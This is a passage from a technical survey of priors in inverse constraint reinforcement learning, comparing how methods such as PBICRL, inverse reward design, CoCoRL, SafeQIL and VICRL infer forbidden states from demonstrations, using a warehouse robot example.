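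This is a Gaussian process whose covariance depends on shared features instead of distance. Unlike in the yes-or-no version, the weights can cancel out, which is risky. If a driver crosses a cell that is both red and brightly lit, the learner may conclude that bright light makes red flooring acceptable, whereas with a hard constraint it would have concluded that red flooring is not forbidden at all.

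### Indicators and penalties from ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown combine the two approaches in PBICRL, their algorithm for learning from sorted groups of demonstrations. With a yes-or-no indicator $c$ and a penalty weight $w_p$ for each feature, the reward in a state is

$$r(s) = (w_n + c \circ w_p)^\top \phi(s),$$

where $w_n$ contains the known reward weights and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The probability that a person prefers demonstration $i$ to demonstration $j$ is

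$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m} + e^{\beta \bar r_j}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is a demonstration's average reward per step, $\beta$ controls how consistent the preferences are, and the margin $m$ favors a larger gap between groups that the person considers far apart. Some of the demonstrations break the constraints, so a feature can appear in them and still be forbidden. A feature is more likely to be forbidden if it appears more often in the bad groups.

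In one simulation, a point moved towards a goal past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. Given three groups of 60 demonstrations, PBICRL correctly identified which two of the four features were constraints. A version without indicators also penalised features that had no penalty. In two simulated running tasks that limited how far forward the robot could go, PBICRL's estimate was typically within half a unit of the true limit. The method of Gaurav and colleagues was off by 8 to 10 units and tended to put the limit close to the starting point. But PBICRL had 100 examples of bad behaviour to learn from, while the other method had no examples labelled as bad.

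These experiments don't show what happens to an untested feature, but the printed algorithms do. If a feature has the same average value in every demonstration, the flat prior described earlier leaves its indicator at 1 about half the time. Each proposal also adds a random normal step to the feature's penalty. These steps don't change the likelihood, so the algorithm accepts all of them and the penalty drifts without converging.

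After 2,500 steps with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the penalty will typically have moved about 50 units from where it started, a distance comparable to the true penalties of 10 and 100. Its final value depends on the starting point, the step size and how long the program ran. Papadimitriou and Brown call the output the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable value under the posterior. Without a prior, this is just the value with the highest likelihood, and for an untested feature all values have the same likelihood. A normal prior on the penalties would stop the drift, and the belief about an untested feature's penalty would then be the prior.

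### A terrain missing from training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gave an early account of this situation. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot, Rob, that will travel over grass and dirt. She forgets that there might be lava. If Rob follows her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava, because the function doesn't penalise that.

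Their proposal is that Rob should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants in the environments she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts of a robot that follows them in the training environment. If her true weights are $w$, she writes $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)},$$

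where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing them. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If it was independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is identical to its prior.

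Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show how Rob can approximate this inference. He works out how a robot would behave in training under Alice's reward, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if he had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour. An untested feature therefore poses much the same problem whether Rob learns from a written reward or from a set of trips.

The posterior alone won't keep Rob out of the lava, because a planner that maximises expected reward uses only the mean of each weight. In one version of the experiment, Alice's reward was +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. If Rob's estimates matched these and his prior mean for lava were zero, he would rather drive over lava than over grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible weights from the posterior and have Rob choose the path with the best worst-case reward. The lava weight varies widely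 between draws, so its worst case is bad.

How bad the worst draw is depends on the prior's spread and the number of draws. With a standard normal prior, the worst of 10 draws averages about −1.5 and the worst of 1,000 about −3.2. Caution also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average feature counts from training, which encourages Rob to do what he would have done there.

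The experiments used grid maps where 5% of the test cells were lava. Risk-averse Rob entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Rob also handled a version with confounded features, where two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training but differed on lava, which one of them registered as the target. Training didn't show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so Rob went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

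Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method. Rob would avoid a giant pot of gold just as he avoids lava, because his prior for an unfamiliar thing is the same whether it turns out to be good or bad. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this.

### Rules as compound features

A ban such as "no red flooring under a low ceiling" combines two features. Rules can also refer to the past. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that must reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it has stepped in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. Whether the charging tile is forbidden depends on how the robot got there, so no list of forbidden tiles can express the rule.

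They write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "once" and "since" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The robot started with the part about charging and lava. It searched for the rest among 930 candidate rules that a small grammar could generate from the four tile colours, and after five demonstrations it picked the right one.

The prior was uniform over the candidates, apart from excluding rules that the demonstrator obeyed less often than random behaviour would. When every demonstration obeys a rule, its posterior probability is proportional to

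$$\frac{1}{\tilde\varphi^{\,N}},$$

where $\tilde\varphi$ is the probability that an agent taking random actions would meet both the known requirements and the new rule. So if two rules fit all the demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one wins. Scobee and Sastry ran into the same tendency with their uniform prior. Here the grammar keeps it in check, because it can't produce a rule that simply lists every unvisited tile. Most of the prior's influence therefore comes from the choice of grammar, which gives probability zero to any rule it can't express.

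Comparing demonstrations with random actions also changes which states count as no-evidence states. A driver with a delivery to make would almost never cross cell C, but one who reached the goal by random steps might cross it on 30% of trips. Twenty trips without a crossing would then give a Bayes factor of about 1,250 for a ban on C, although the drivers had only taken sensible routes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, later adapted a different demonstrator model to estimate the posterior, using a method whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the task.

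In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) make stronger assumptions about which rules to expect. A task in their model consists of conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must complete, and an order for the subtasks. The prior includes each candidate condition, such as staying out of a particular danger zone, with probability 0.8, so it treats constraints as common rather than rare.

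Their main likelihood function doubles the probability of a demonstration for every clause in the rule, provided that the demonstration satisfies the whole rule. A demonstration satisfies "never enter zone 7" even if its path was nowhere near zone 7. The odds that the ban is real therefore double with each trip, from 4 to 1 at the start to 128 to 1 after five trips and about 4 million to 1 after 20. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to assuming that an unconstrained demonstrator would enter each candidate zone on half of all trips.

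Shah and colleagues present this function as a substitute for use when the learner has no model of the environment or the demonstrator. They also tried giving all satisfied rules the same likelihood, which would leave the probability of the untested ban at 80%. Their inferred rules were over 90% similar to the true ones, both in a simulated world and in a task of setting a dinner table. But the agent in the simulated world was programmed to avoid threats, which suits a prior under which most candidate bans are likely to be real. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to executions that a person has labelled unacceptable, which could provide direct evidence about bans that good demonstrations never test.

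A prior over rules can also extend a prohibition from one person to another. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), each agent has a prior over sets of norms that it expects all agents to follow nearly all the time, and it updates that prior by observing whether others comply. Seeing one agent avoid something can therefore change what an observer expects of agents it has never watched. Because the observer expects occasional lapses, a single violation doesn't establish that a feature is permitted everywhere.

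### Preferring short rules

Another way to choose between rules is to give shorter ones a higher prior probability, for instance by halving the probability for each extra bit needed to write the rule down. Suppose one rule forbids red flooring, and another forbids red flooring within 10 metres of the entrance. Cell A is near the entrance and C isn't, so the two rules fit the trips equally well but differ on C. If the second rule takes 8 more bits to write, the prior odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the first, and C has a 99.6% chance of being forbidden. If the language has a short word for "near the entrance" that takes only 2 bits, the chance falls to 80%. The preference for simplicity therefore depends on the choice of vocabulary.

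Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use a preference of this kind to learn rules in temporal logic without a fixed template. One part of their method breeds candidate rules by recombining and mutating them, and another trains a robot to earn as much reward as possible under the best rule so far. A rule scores highly if it rejects many of the trained robot's trips, and scores zero if it rejects any of the expert's. To choose which rules to breed from, the method then subtracts

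$$\zeta\,\bar F\,(|V|-2)^2,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of symbols in the rule, $\bar F$ is the average score of the current candidates, and $\zeta$ is a constant. The penalty works like a simplicity prior, except that its strength changes with $\bar F$ as the search goes on.

Cho and colleagues tested the learned rules in environments that differed from the demonstrations. In two navigation tasks, the coloured regions changed in number, size and position. In a third task, a roller had to press on surfaces with new shapes. In the fourth, a gripper trained on holes tilted by up to 10 degrees had to insert a peg into holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. The five comparison methods broke the true constraint on more than 85.9% of trips, except for one method that often got stuck at the start of the roller task. ILCL had the lowest violation rates, but still broke the constraint on 63.3% of trips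 in the peg task.

Cho and colleagues attribute that figure partly to their strict measure, which counts a single bad time step as a violation, and partly to the training method, which lets the robot accept small violations in exchange for reward. When they checked one learned rule per task using only trips that obeyed it, an average of 7.8% of those trips broke the true constraint. This suggests that the rules themselves transferred fairly well. However, the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of rules over other representations, because all four tasks had constraints that depended on history, and three of the five alternatives could only learn constraints on individual states and actions.

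One of the rules ILCL learned fits the demonstrations well but differs from the true rule. The true rule was to stay away from red at all times, and to stay away from blue until reaching green. The learned rule was to stay away from both red and blue until reaching green. Apart from small differences in the distances, the two rules agree unless the robot starts at green, where the learned rule is satisfied immediately and permits red. Demonstrations that start elsewhere can't reveal this difference.

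### When the list of features is incomplete

With all these methods, a learner can only attribute a ban to features on its list. Suppose the drivers avoided A because the floor there is weak, but the list includes floor coverings and not floor strength. The learner assigns 99.93% probability to red flooring being forbidden, so it wrongly avoids C. It also assigns zero probability to a ban on any weak spot with an ordinary covering, so it may send a heavy robot over one. More trips of the same kind would only increase its confidence that red flooring is forbidden.

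The problem would be detectable if A had an ordinary covering. The drivers crossed ordinary flooring elsewhere, so no ban on the list could explain why they avoided A, and the record would have a probability of about 1 in 27,000 under every remaining hypothesis. Applying Bayes' rule wouldn't reveal this, because it only compares hypotheses with each other, but a designer who checked how well the best one fits would see that something was missing. The objection is therefore most serious when a listed feature happens to coincide with the real reason for avoiding A.

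The inverse reward design experiments come closer to testing it than any others described here. In the harder versions, Rob had no lava indicator and received 50 numerical measurements for each cell. When Alice's reward was a linear function of these measurements, Rob avoided lava about as well as he did with an indicator. When her reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier forced lava into one of these familiar categories, so Rob could mistake it for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their linear model would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, because no weighting of those values would represent the true reward well.

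The experiments on PBICRL and ILCL can't settle the matter, because the researchers supplied the relevant features. Shah and colleagues likewise assume that all the required propositions are known. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows features learned by another technique instead of handwritten ones, but they must still be in place before inference starts.

Leaving room for unlisted reasons makes the learner less overconfident. The 5% prior on individual cells did this earlier when it reduced the belief about C from 99.93% to 54%. It also raises the belief about D from zero to 5%. The learner can still become confident about a general ban if drivers avoid the same feature in several places. If they avoid two red cells on separate busy routes, each as clearly as A, the probability that red is forbidden rises from 51% to 95%. With three cells it reaches 99.8%, because it would be an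 unlikely coincidence for each cell to have its own separate reason. Even then, the real reason could be an unlisted feature that all the red cells on busy routes share and C lacks.

Designers can also lengthen the list, perhaps with suggestions from a language model, but this makes confounding worse. Suppose cell A has ten features that no demonstrated cell has, each with a 1% prior probability of being forbidden. After the trips, a distant cell with one of these features has a 10% chance of being forbidden, and a cell with five has a 51% chance. Only a cell with all ten is almost certainly forbidden.

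## Priors that forbid whatever was not demonstrated

Each prior so far lets the robot enter some places that no driver went near. A stricter approach treats every undemonstrated state as forbidden until there is evidence that it is permitted. On the example floor, the robot would then keep out of cells B, C, D and E as firmly as A.

### The case for prohibition by default

Trips that don't pass through cell C can't show that it is permitted. If a robot crosses C because constraints are usually rare, it is relying on an assumption about buildings.

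Entering a forbidden state is also often much worse than taking an unnecessary detour. Suppose a detour around C adds one minute, and driving into a hazard there would be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. Crossing C is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is forbidden is below about 1 in 10,000. A sparsity prior of 5% is 500 times that threshold, and it would be hard to justify a much lower figure for a place nobody has seen. Even if each no-evidence cell has only an independent 0.1% chance of being forbidden, a robot that enters 1,000 of them over its working life has a 63% chance of entering at least one forbidden cell.

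A learner that forbids undemonstrated states by default also needs to know less about the demonstrators. It only has to know that they were safe where they went, whereas a learner that treats avoidance as evidence of a constraint has to know the reward and predict where an unconstrained demonstrator would have gone.

### Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

A robot that could only replay recorded trips would be of little use for new errands. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that lets the robot do more than replay them. The demonstrators share the same soft constraints but can have different rewards, which the learner doesn't know.

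CoCoRL describes each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by its expected feature totals:

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a state and action, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later steps count less. Each constraint has unknown weights $w_j$ and an unknown cap $b_j$, and a policy is safe if $w_j^\top F(\pi) \leq b_j$ for every $j$.

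If two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are safe, any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs is safe as well, because

$$w_j^\top\big(\lambda F(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)F(\pi_2)\big) \leq \lambda b_j + (1-\lambda) b_j = b_j$$

for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the weights and caps are, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the demonstrated points.

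For example, suppose one driver averages 10 seconds per trip above walking speed and 0 seconds within a metre of other people, while another averages 0 and 6 seconds. A policy with 5 and 3 seconds is halfway between them, so it must be safe. A policy with 8 and 5 seconds is outside the hull. It would be safe under separate caps of 10 and 6 seconds, but not under a single cap on a weighted sum of the two. Even a policy with 3 seconds and 1 second is outside the hull and could be unsafe, because the demonstrations don't rule out a constraint that sets a minimum, as some motorways do for speed.

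Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set a learner can call safe without further assumptions. The sides of the hull could be the true constraints, in which case every policy outside it would be unsafe.

The guarantee assumes that every demonstrated policy was safe and that the costs are linear in features the designer supplies. It covers expected totals, so an individual trip can still go badly. If the learner has to estimate the totals from a limited number of trips, the guarantee holds only up to a small margin and with high probability.

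Even under prohibition by default, whether the robot may enter an undemonstrated cell depends on the features. If the features count visits to each cell separately, every demonstration has a total of zero for cells B to E, and so does every mixture of demonstrations. Any route through those cells is therefore outside the hull. If the features record only floor type, a route over ordinary flooring through B or D can have the same totals as a demonstrated route, and the learner will accept it. C and E remain forbidden because no driver touched red flooring or E's surface.

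Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit ten of the cells. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe value as demonstrations accumulated. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards, did not learn safe policies. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection and then had to drive straight across. It stayed safe on this new task. It also stayed safe when the researchers replaced defensive traffic with aggressive traffic, a change that made replaying the demonstrated policies unsafe.

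Reaching high rewards in the simulator took about 200 demonstrations. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the researchers substituted a controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. Part of the safety record therefore comes from that controller, although every policy the optimiser did find in the hull was also safe.

In theory, if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal, the robot's expected loss from staying inside the hull falls to zero as the number of demonstrators grows. But this result assumes that the robot's future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. If no driver ever has an errand beyond C, adding more drivers will not bring C into the hull.

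### Holding down the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, a 2026 method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, applies a softer version of the same idea without inferring a constraint. It is a form of Q-learning, in which a robot learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. This value is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy.

SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability $d(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In effect, the robot's reward at each step becomes

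$$d(s)\, r(s,a) + (1-d(s)) \log d(s).$$

In a familiar state, $d$ is close to 1 and the robot earns the ordinary reward. At $d = 0.01$ it gets almost none of that reward and loses about 4.6 per step. The method also looks up a similar demonstrated state for each unfamiliar one and penalises the unfamiliar state's value if it exceeds the demonstrated state's. This is meant to stop a large reward in an unfamiliar state from making that state more attractive than familiar ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove this ordering for a yes-or-no classifier but note that it isn't guaranteed when the classifier outputs probabilities.

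They tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each. The table gives the average reward per episode, then the average cost of safety violations. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the constraints. VICRL is the variational method from the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues.

| Task | SafeQIL | Ordinary reinforcement learning | VICRL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
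| Reach a goal among obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% on the first task and by 77% to 93% on the others. But it earned much less reward and was still far from safe. The human had no violations on any task and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four, so the need to avoid violations doesn't fully explain the lost reward. Some of the averages are uncertain because each method had only three training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's average cost was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

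When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the penalty for unfamiliar states on the first task, the cost rose from 34 to 45. When they instead removed the cap on those states' values, the average cost fell to 29 but varied much more between runs. The penalty therefore seems to do more to prevent violations, while the cap mainly makes the results steadier.

A prior that forbids undemonstrated states should gradually forbid less as demonstrations are added, because more states become familiar. But when Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations in two tasks, SafeQIL's balance of reward and safety generally got worse, as did that of most other methods. They suspect that the human demonstrator's habits drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions.

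SafeQIL also does not account for why a state is missing from the demonstrations. A classifier that only separates demonstrated states from others can treat cells A and C alike.

### A high prior or a worst-case rule

In Bayesian terms, forbidding states by default can be either a belief or a rule for acting on beliefs. As a belief, it is a prior that gives each state, say, an independent 99% chance of being forbidden. If a demonstration visits a state, that probability falls to zero. If the demonstrations give no evidence about a state, it stays at 99%. For a learner that keeps only the most probable constraint set, the 50% prior discussed earlier has much the same effect.

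As a decision rule, such a prior means entering only states that every constraint consistent with the demonstrations permits. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) defines a "guaranteed safe" state this way. Its test mirrors the earlier one for provably unsafe cells. If some consistent constraints permit a state and others forbid it, the test returns "unsure", and a worst-case planner avoids the state. CoCoRL applies the same rule to whole policies.

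Under the worst-case rule, all that matters about a prior probability is whether it is zero. The designer still has a lot of influence through the choice of what to rule out. In the earlier example of points on a line, the rule permits point 1 if the prior allows one obstacle and forbids it if the prior allows two. Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can't limit the number of obstacles, because there may always be some that never affected a demonstration. Their 2018 method, which assumed nothing about the obstacles' shape, could guarantee only that visited cells were safe.

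Before any new evidence, a robot with the 99% prior and a robot with the worst-case rule both stay out of C. If a driver then crosses C, both will enter it. They differ when the new evidence is good but imperfect. Suppose a camera reports that C is clear, and this report is 20 times as probable if C is permitted as if it is forbidden. The robot with the 99% prior enters once it is 95% sure that C is permitted. The robot with the worst-case rule starts with a 5% prior.

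| Independent "clear" reports | Belief that C is forbidden, 99% prior | Enters? | Belief that C is forbidden, 5% prior | Enters under the worst-case rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | no | 5% | no |
| 1 | 83% | no | 0.26% | no |
| 2 | 20% | no | 0.013% | no |
| 3 | 1.2% | yes | 0.0007% | no |

The robot with the worst-case rule is far more confident that C is safe, but it will never go in, because no number of imperfect reports can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero.

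The same thing happens to a learner that keeps every prior for C, from 0 to 100%, instead of choosing one. It can update each one with every report, but the range stays the same because, for any amount of evidence, some priors are close enough to 100% to barely change. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the generalised Bayes rule, a way of updating imprecise probabilities, can't update without prior information, however strong the data. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that it could also make beliefs depend on whether someone receives evidence before or after becoming aware of a new possibility. Limiting the priors to at most 99% would solve the problem here, since three reports would then lower the highest probability to 1.2%. But that limit is itself prior information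 that the demonstrations don't provide.

The 99% prior responds to evidence, but it describes a warehouse poorly. If it were accurate, a route through 30 cells would have a 1 in $10^{60}$ chance of being entirely open. A learner that estimates the rate of forbidden cells from the demonstrations would soon abandon it. If the prior on the rate has a mean of 99% and the weight of 20 earlier observations, then finding 30 permitted cells and one forbidden cell lowers the mean to 41%, and the learner becomes much less cautious.

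It therefore seems better to give the robot realistic beliefs and a strict but finite safety requirement, such as 99.99%. The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* separates beliefs from decisions this way. It weighs performance against the constraints that might exist and replans as new data change its beliefs. Designers can also make the robot more cautious without changing its beliefs by raising the penalty for a violation.

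### What the demonstrator never needed to do

The main objection to prohibition by default is that the robot may have to do something the demonstrator never needed to do. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot without a sense of touch would have to turn the fruit and look at it from all sides, which no demonstration shows because people don't need to do it.

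They analyse the problem with a version of a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger worth −100, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest case, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it opens the door with the gold and never listens.

A robot that doesn't know where the tiger is sees the expert open each door half the time. If it copies this, it picks a door at random and gets an average of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$ one step later, for a discounted return of $-45\gamma$. If it listens first, it gets $-1$ and then 10 on the next step, for a return of $10\gamma - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are about −43 and 8.5.

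If every undemonstrated state is forbidden, the learner cannot listen for the tiger, because the expert never entered a listening state. It cannot open a door either, because that may lead to the tiger, another state the expert never entered. The puzzle has no other actions, so a strict learner has nothing it is allowed to do. If it could also stand still, like the car at the intersection, its return would be zero. That is much better than copying the expert, which supports the case for caution, but worse than giving up 1 to find out where the tiger is.

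Methods that penalise states rather than forbid them can fail in the same way. Vuorio and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can penalise every unvisited state equally. If the learned penalty for listening is greater than 55 (ignoring the discount), a robot that has to open a door will guess which one rather than listen first.

The problem could also arise in a warehouse. Suppose the drivers hear over the radio which of two aisles is blocked. A robot without a radio could find out by stopping in cell D, which has a view of both aisles, but no driver had a reason to stop there. If D is off limits, the robot has to guess or stay where it is.

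Vuorio and colleagues solve this by adding a separate prior for the cost of exploring. They first infer a distribution over rewards from the expert's behaviour. The designer then lists the states and actions the robot may use to gather information, gives them a reward of $k$ times the maximum reward, and sets a probability distribution over $k$. The robot then learns the policy with the highest expected return given everything it is unsure about. In the tiger puzzle the maximum reward is 10, so the true cost of listening corresponds to $k = -0.1$.

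In the experiments, listening was informative but not always right. With higher values of $k$, the robot listened more often before choosing a door and found the gold more often. At $k = 1$, however, listening was worth as much as the gold, and the robot never opened a door. In a larger maze, intermediate values of $k$ led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward function, while a robot without the extra prior began by choosing a door at random.

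Defenders of prohibition by default can reply that someone has to supply this prior. Vuorio and colleagues agree that the problem can't be solved without it, because the expert's behaviour doesn't show which states are safe to explore. They know that listening is safe in their puzzle because they designed the puzzle that way. If listening had meant leaning over a pit, the expert's demonstrations would have been the same, and a learner that refused to listen would have been right.

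The designer still only has to list the places where the robot may look around, which is less work than describing the whole building. Vuorio and colleagues leave the design of such priors to people working on particular problems. For large environments, they suggest compiling the list from the safe behaviour of agents that are not experts at the task. In the warehouse, a cleaner who regularly crosses D could show that it is permitted, even though no delivery driver stops there.

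## The unstated priors of neural constraint models

Many recent ICRL methods represent the constraint as a neural network that takes a description of a state and action and outputs how permissible they are. Their designers often don't state a prior. But the network still outputs a number for cell C, and if the demonstrations provide no evidence about C, that number must come from something other than the demonstrations.

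### How a network fills in the gaps

Suppose drivers use the first 10 metres of an aisle, and the training data also include simulated trips as far as 12 metres, labelled as violations. After training, a network gives a 5% probability that the 10-metre point is forbidden and a 95% probability that the 12-metre point is. Its output for the 20-metre point depends on its architecture.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network's output is then made of finitely many straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, typically turns this output into a probability. If the probability that a state is forbidden rises from 5% to 95% over two metres, $x$ rises from about −3 to 3, or 3 per metre. At 20 metres $x$ reaches 27, and the probability that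 this point is permitted is about 1 in 500 billion. Networks with other units can fit the data equally well but give different beliefs far from it. With units that level off for large inputs, the belief could stay near 95% forbidden. With bell-shaped units that respond only near particular inputs, the output returns to a constant, much as a GP returns to its prior mean.

The random initial weights matter most for features missing from the training data. Suppose the network has an input that is 1 on cell E's surface and 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent changes each weight on this input in proportion to the input's value, which is zero in every training example, so these weights keep their random starting values. Two runs with the same data but different random seeds can therefore end with opposite beliefs about E. If training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at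 each step, these weights approach zero and the network treats E's surface like ordinary flooring.

Even the units of measurement can act as a prior. Suppose cell A has both red flooring and a low ceiling, and no other training example has either. A single-layer network starts with zero weights on both features and trains until $x$ is −4 for ordinary cells (2% forbidden) and 4 for A (98%). If both features are 0-or-1 inputs, each accounts for half the rise, so a cell with only one of them has a 50% probability of being forbidden. If the designer instead enters the ceiling's drop in feet, which is 3 at A, the ceiling accounts for nine-tenths of the rise, because its weight grows three times as fast and the network then multiplies that weight by the input of 3. A cell with only red flooring now has a 4% probability of being forbidden, and a cell with only the same low ceiling has a 96% probability.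 This gap is slightly wider than the one produced earlier by a tenfold difference in prior probability.

### Where VICRL applies its prior

VICRL, the variational method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, does have an explicit prior. It describes the permissibility $\phi$ of each state-action pair, from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted), with a Beta distribution. A network $f$ outputs two numbers for each pair, and the method converts them into the distribution's parameters:

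$$[\alpha, \beta] = \log\big(1 + e^{f(s,a)}\big).$$

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}_e \mid \phi)\big] - \text{KL}\big[q(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}_e)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_e$ is the set of demonstrations and $q$ is the network's approximation to the posterior. The first term favours constraints that make the demonstrations probable. The second penalises divergence from the prior $p(\phi)$, a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha^0$ and $\beta^0$. To make this penalty easy to compute on small batches of data, Liu and colleagues approximate it with a sum over the state-action pairs in a dataset:

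$$\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{KL}\big[q(\phi \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big].$$

Pairs outside the dataset don't appear in this sum, so nothing keeps the network's outputs for them close to the prior. Suppose the prior is $\text{Beta}(19,1)$, with a mean permissibility of 95%, but the network outputs $\text{Beta}(1,19)$ for crossing cell C, with a mean of 5%. If this crossing were in the dataset, the penalty would be about 63, six times the 10.2 that 20 trips add to the log-likelihood of a ban on cell A. Since the crossing isn't in the dataset, the penalty is zero.

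The paper doesn't specify whether $\mathcal{D}$ includes the learner's own simulated trajectories. If it contains only demonstrations, the prior applies only to states the demonstrator visited, where it is least needed. If it also contains simulated trajectories, the prior also applies to states the simulated robot visited, so it applies to cell C only if the robot went there.

The paper also doesn't give values for $\alpha^0$ and $\beta^0$. Its appendix specifies three hidden layers of 64 units for the robot tasks and refers readers to the published code for other details. But knowing the two values wouldn't be enough to work out VICRL's beliefs about unvisited states. If the network's outputs there are still close to zero, as they often are before training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both about 0.69 and the mean permissibility is 50%, whatever the prior. If the network uses ReLUs and both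 outputs rise with distance from the data, the Beta distribution narrows, so VICRL's estimates become more certain the further a state is from any evidence.

The sum also applies the same prior to each pair separately, as an independent prior would. So any link between states, such as the inference from cell A to cell C, has to come from the network.

### Negative examples from the learner's own trips

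A network trained only on permitted behaviour could fit its data perfectly by permitting everything. ICRL methods therefore also need examples of what to forbid, and they usually get them by letting a simulated robot maximise its reward under the current constraint. In the maximum-entropy methods, including VICRL, the likelihood part of each update follows the gradient

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \sum_t \log \phi\big(s_t^{(i)}, a_t^{(i)}\big) \;-\; N\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\nabla \sum_t \log \phi(\hat s_t, \hat a_t)\Big],$$

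where $\pi$ is the simulated robot's current policy. The first term raises permissibility along the $N$ demonstrations, and the second lowers it along the robot's own trajectories. The two cancel where the robot and the demonstrator go equally often. If only the robot visits a state, its permissibility falls. If neither visits it, the state contributes nothing to the gradient, and its output changes only because the network uses the same weights for other states.

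On the example floor, the simulated robot initially drives through cell A on about 40% of its trips, so A's permissibility falls until the robot stays out. If the robot followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, it would almost never enter cells B to E, so those cells would provide almost no negative examples. But a partly trained robot may enter D by mistake, and the update then lowers D's permissibility because no driver went there. Once the robot drives efficiently, it no longer visits D, and the likelihood gradient has no term at D to undo the change. Some of the final prohibitions may therefore reflect only where the robot drove inefficiently early in training.

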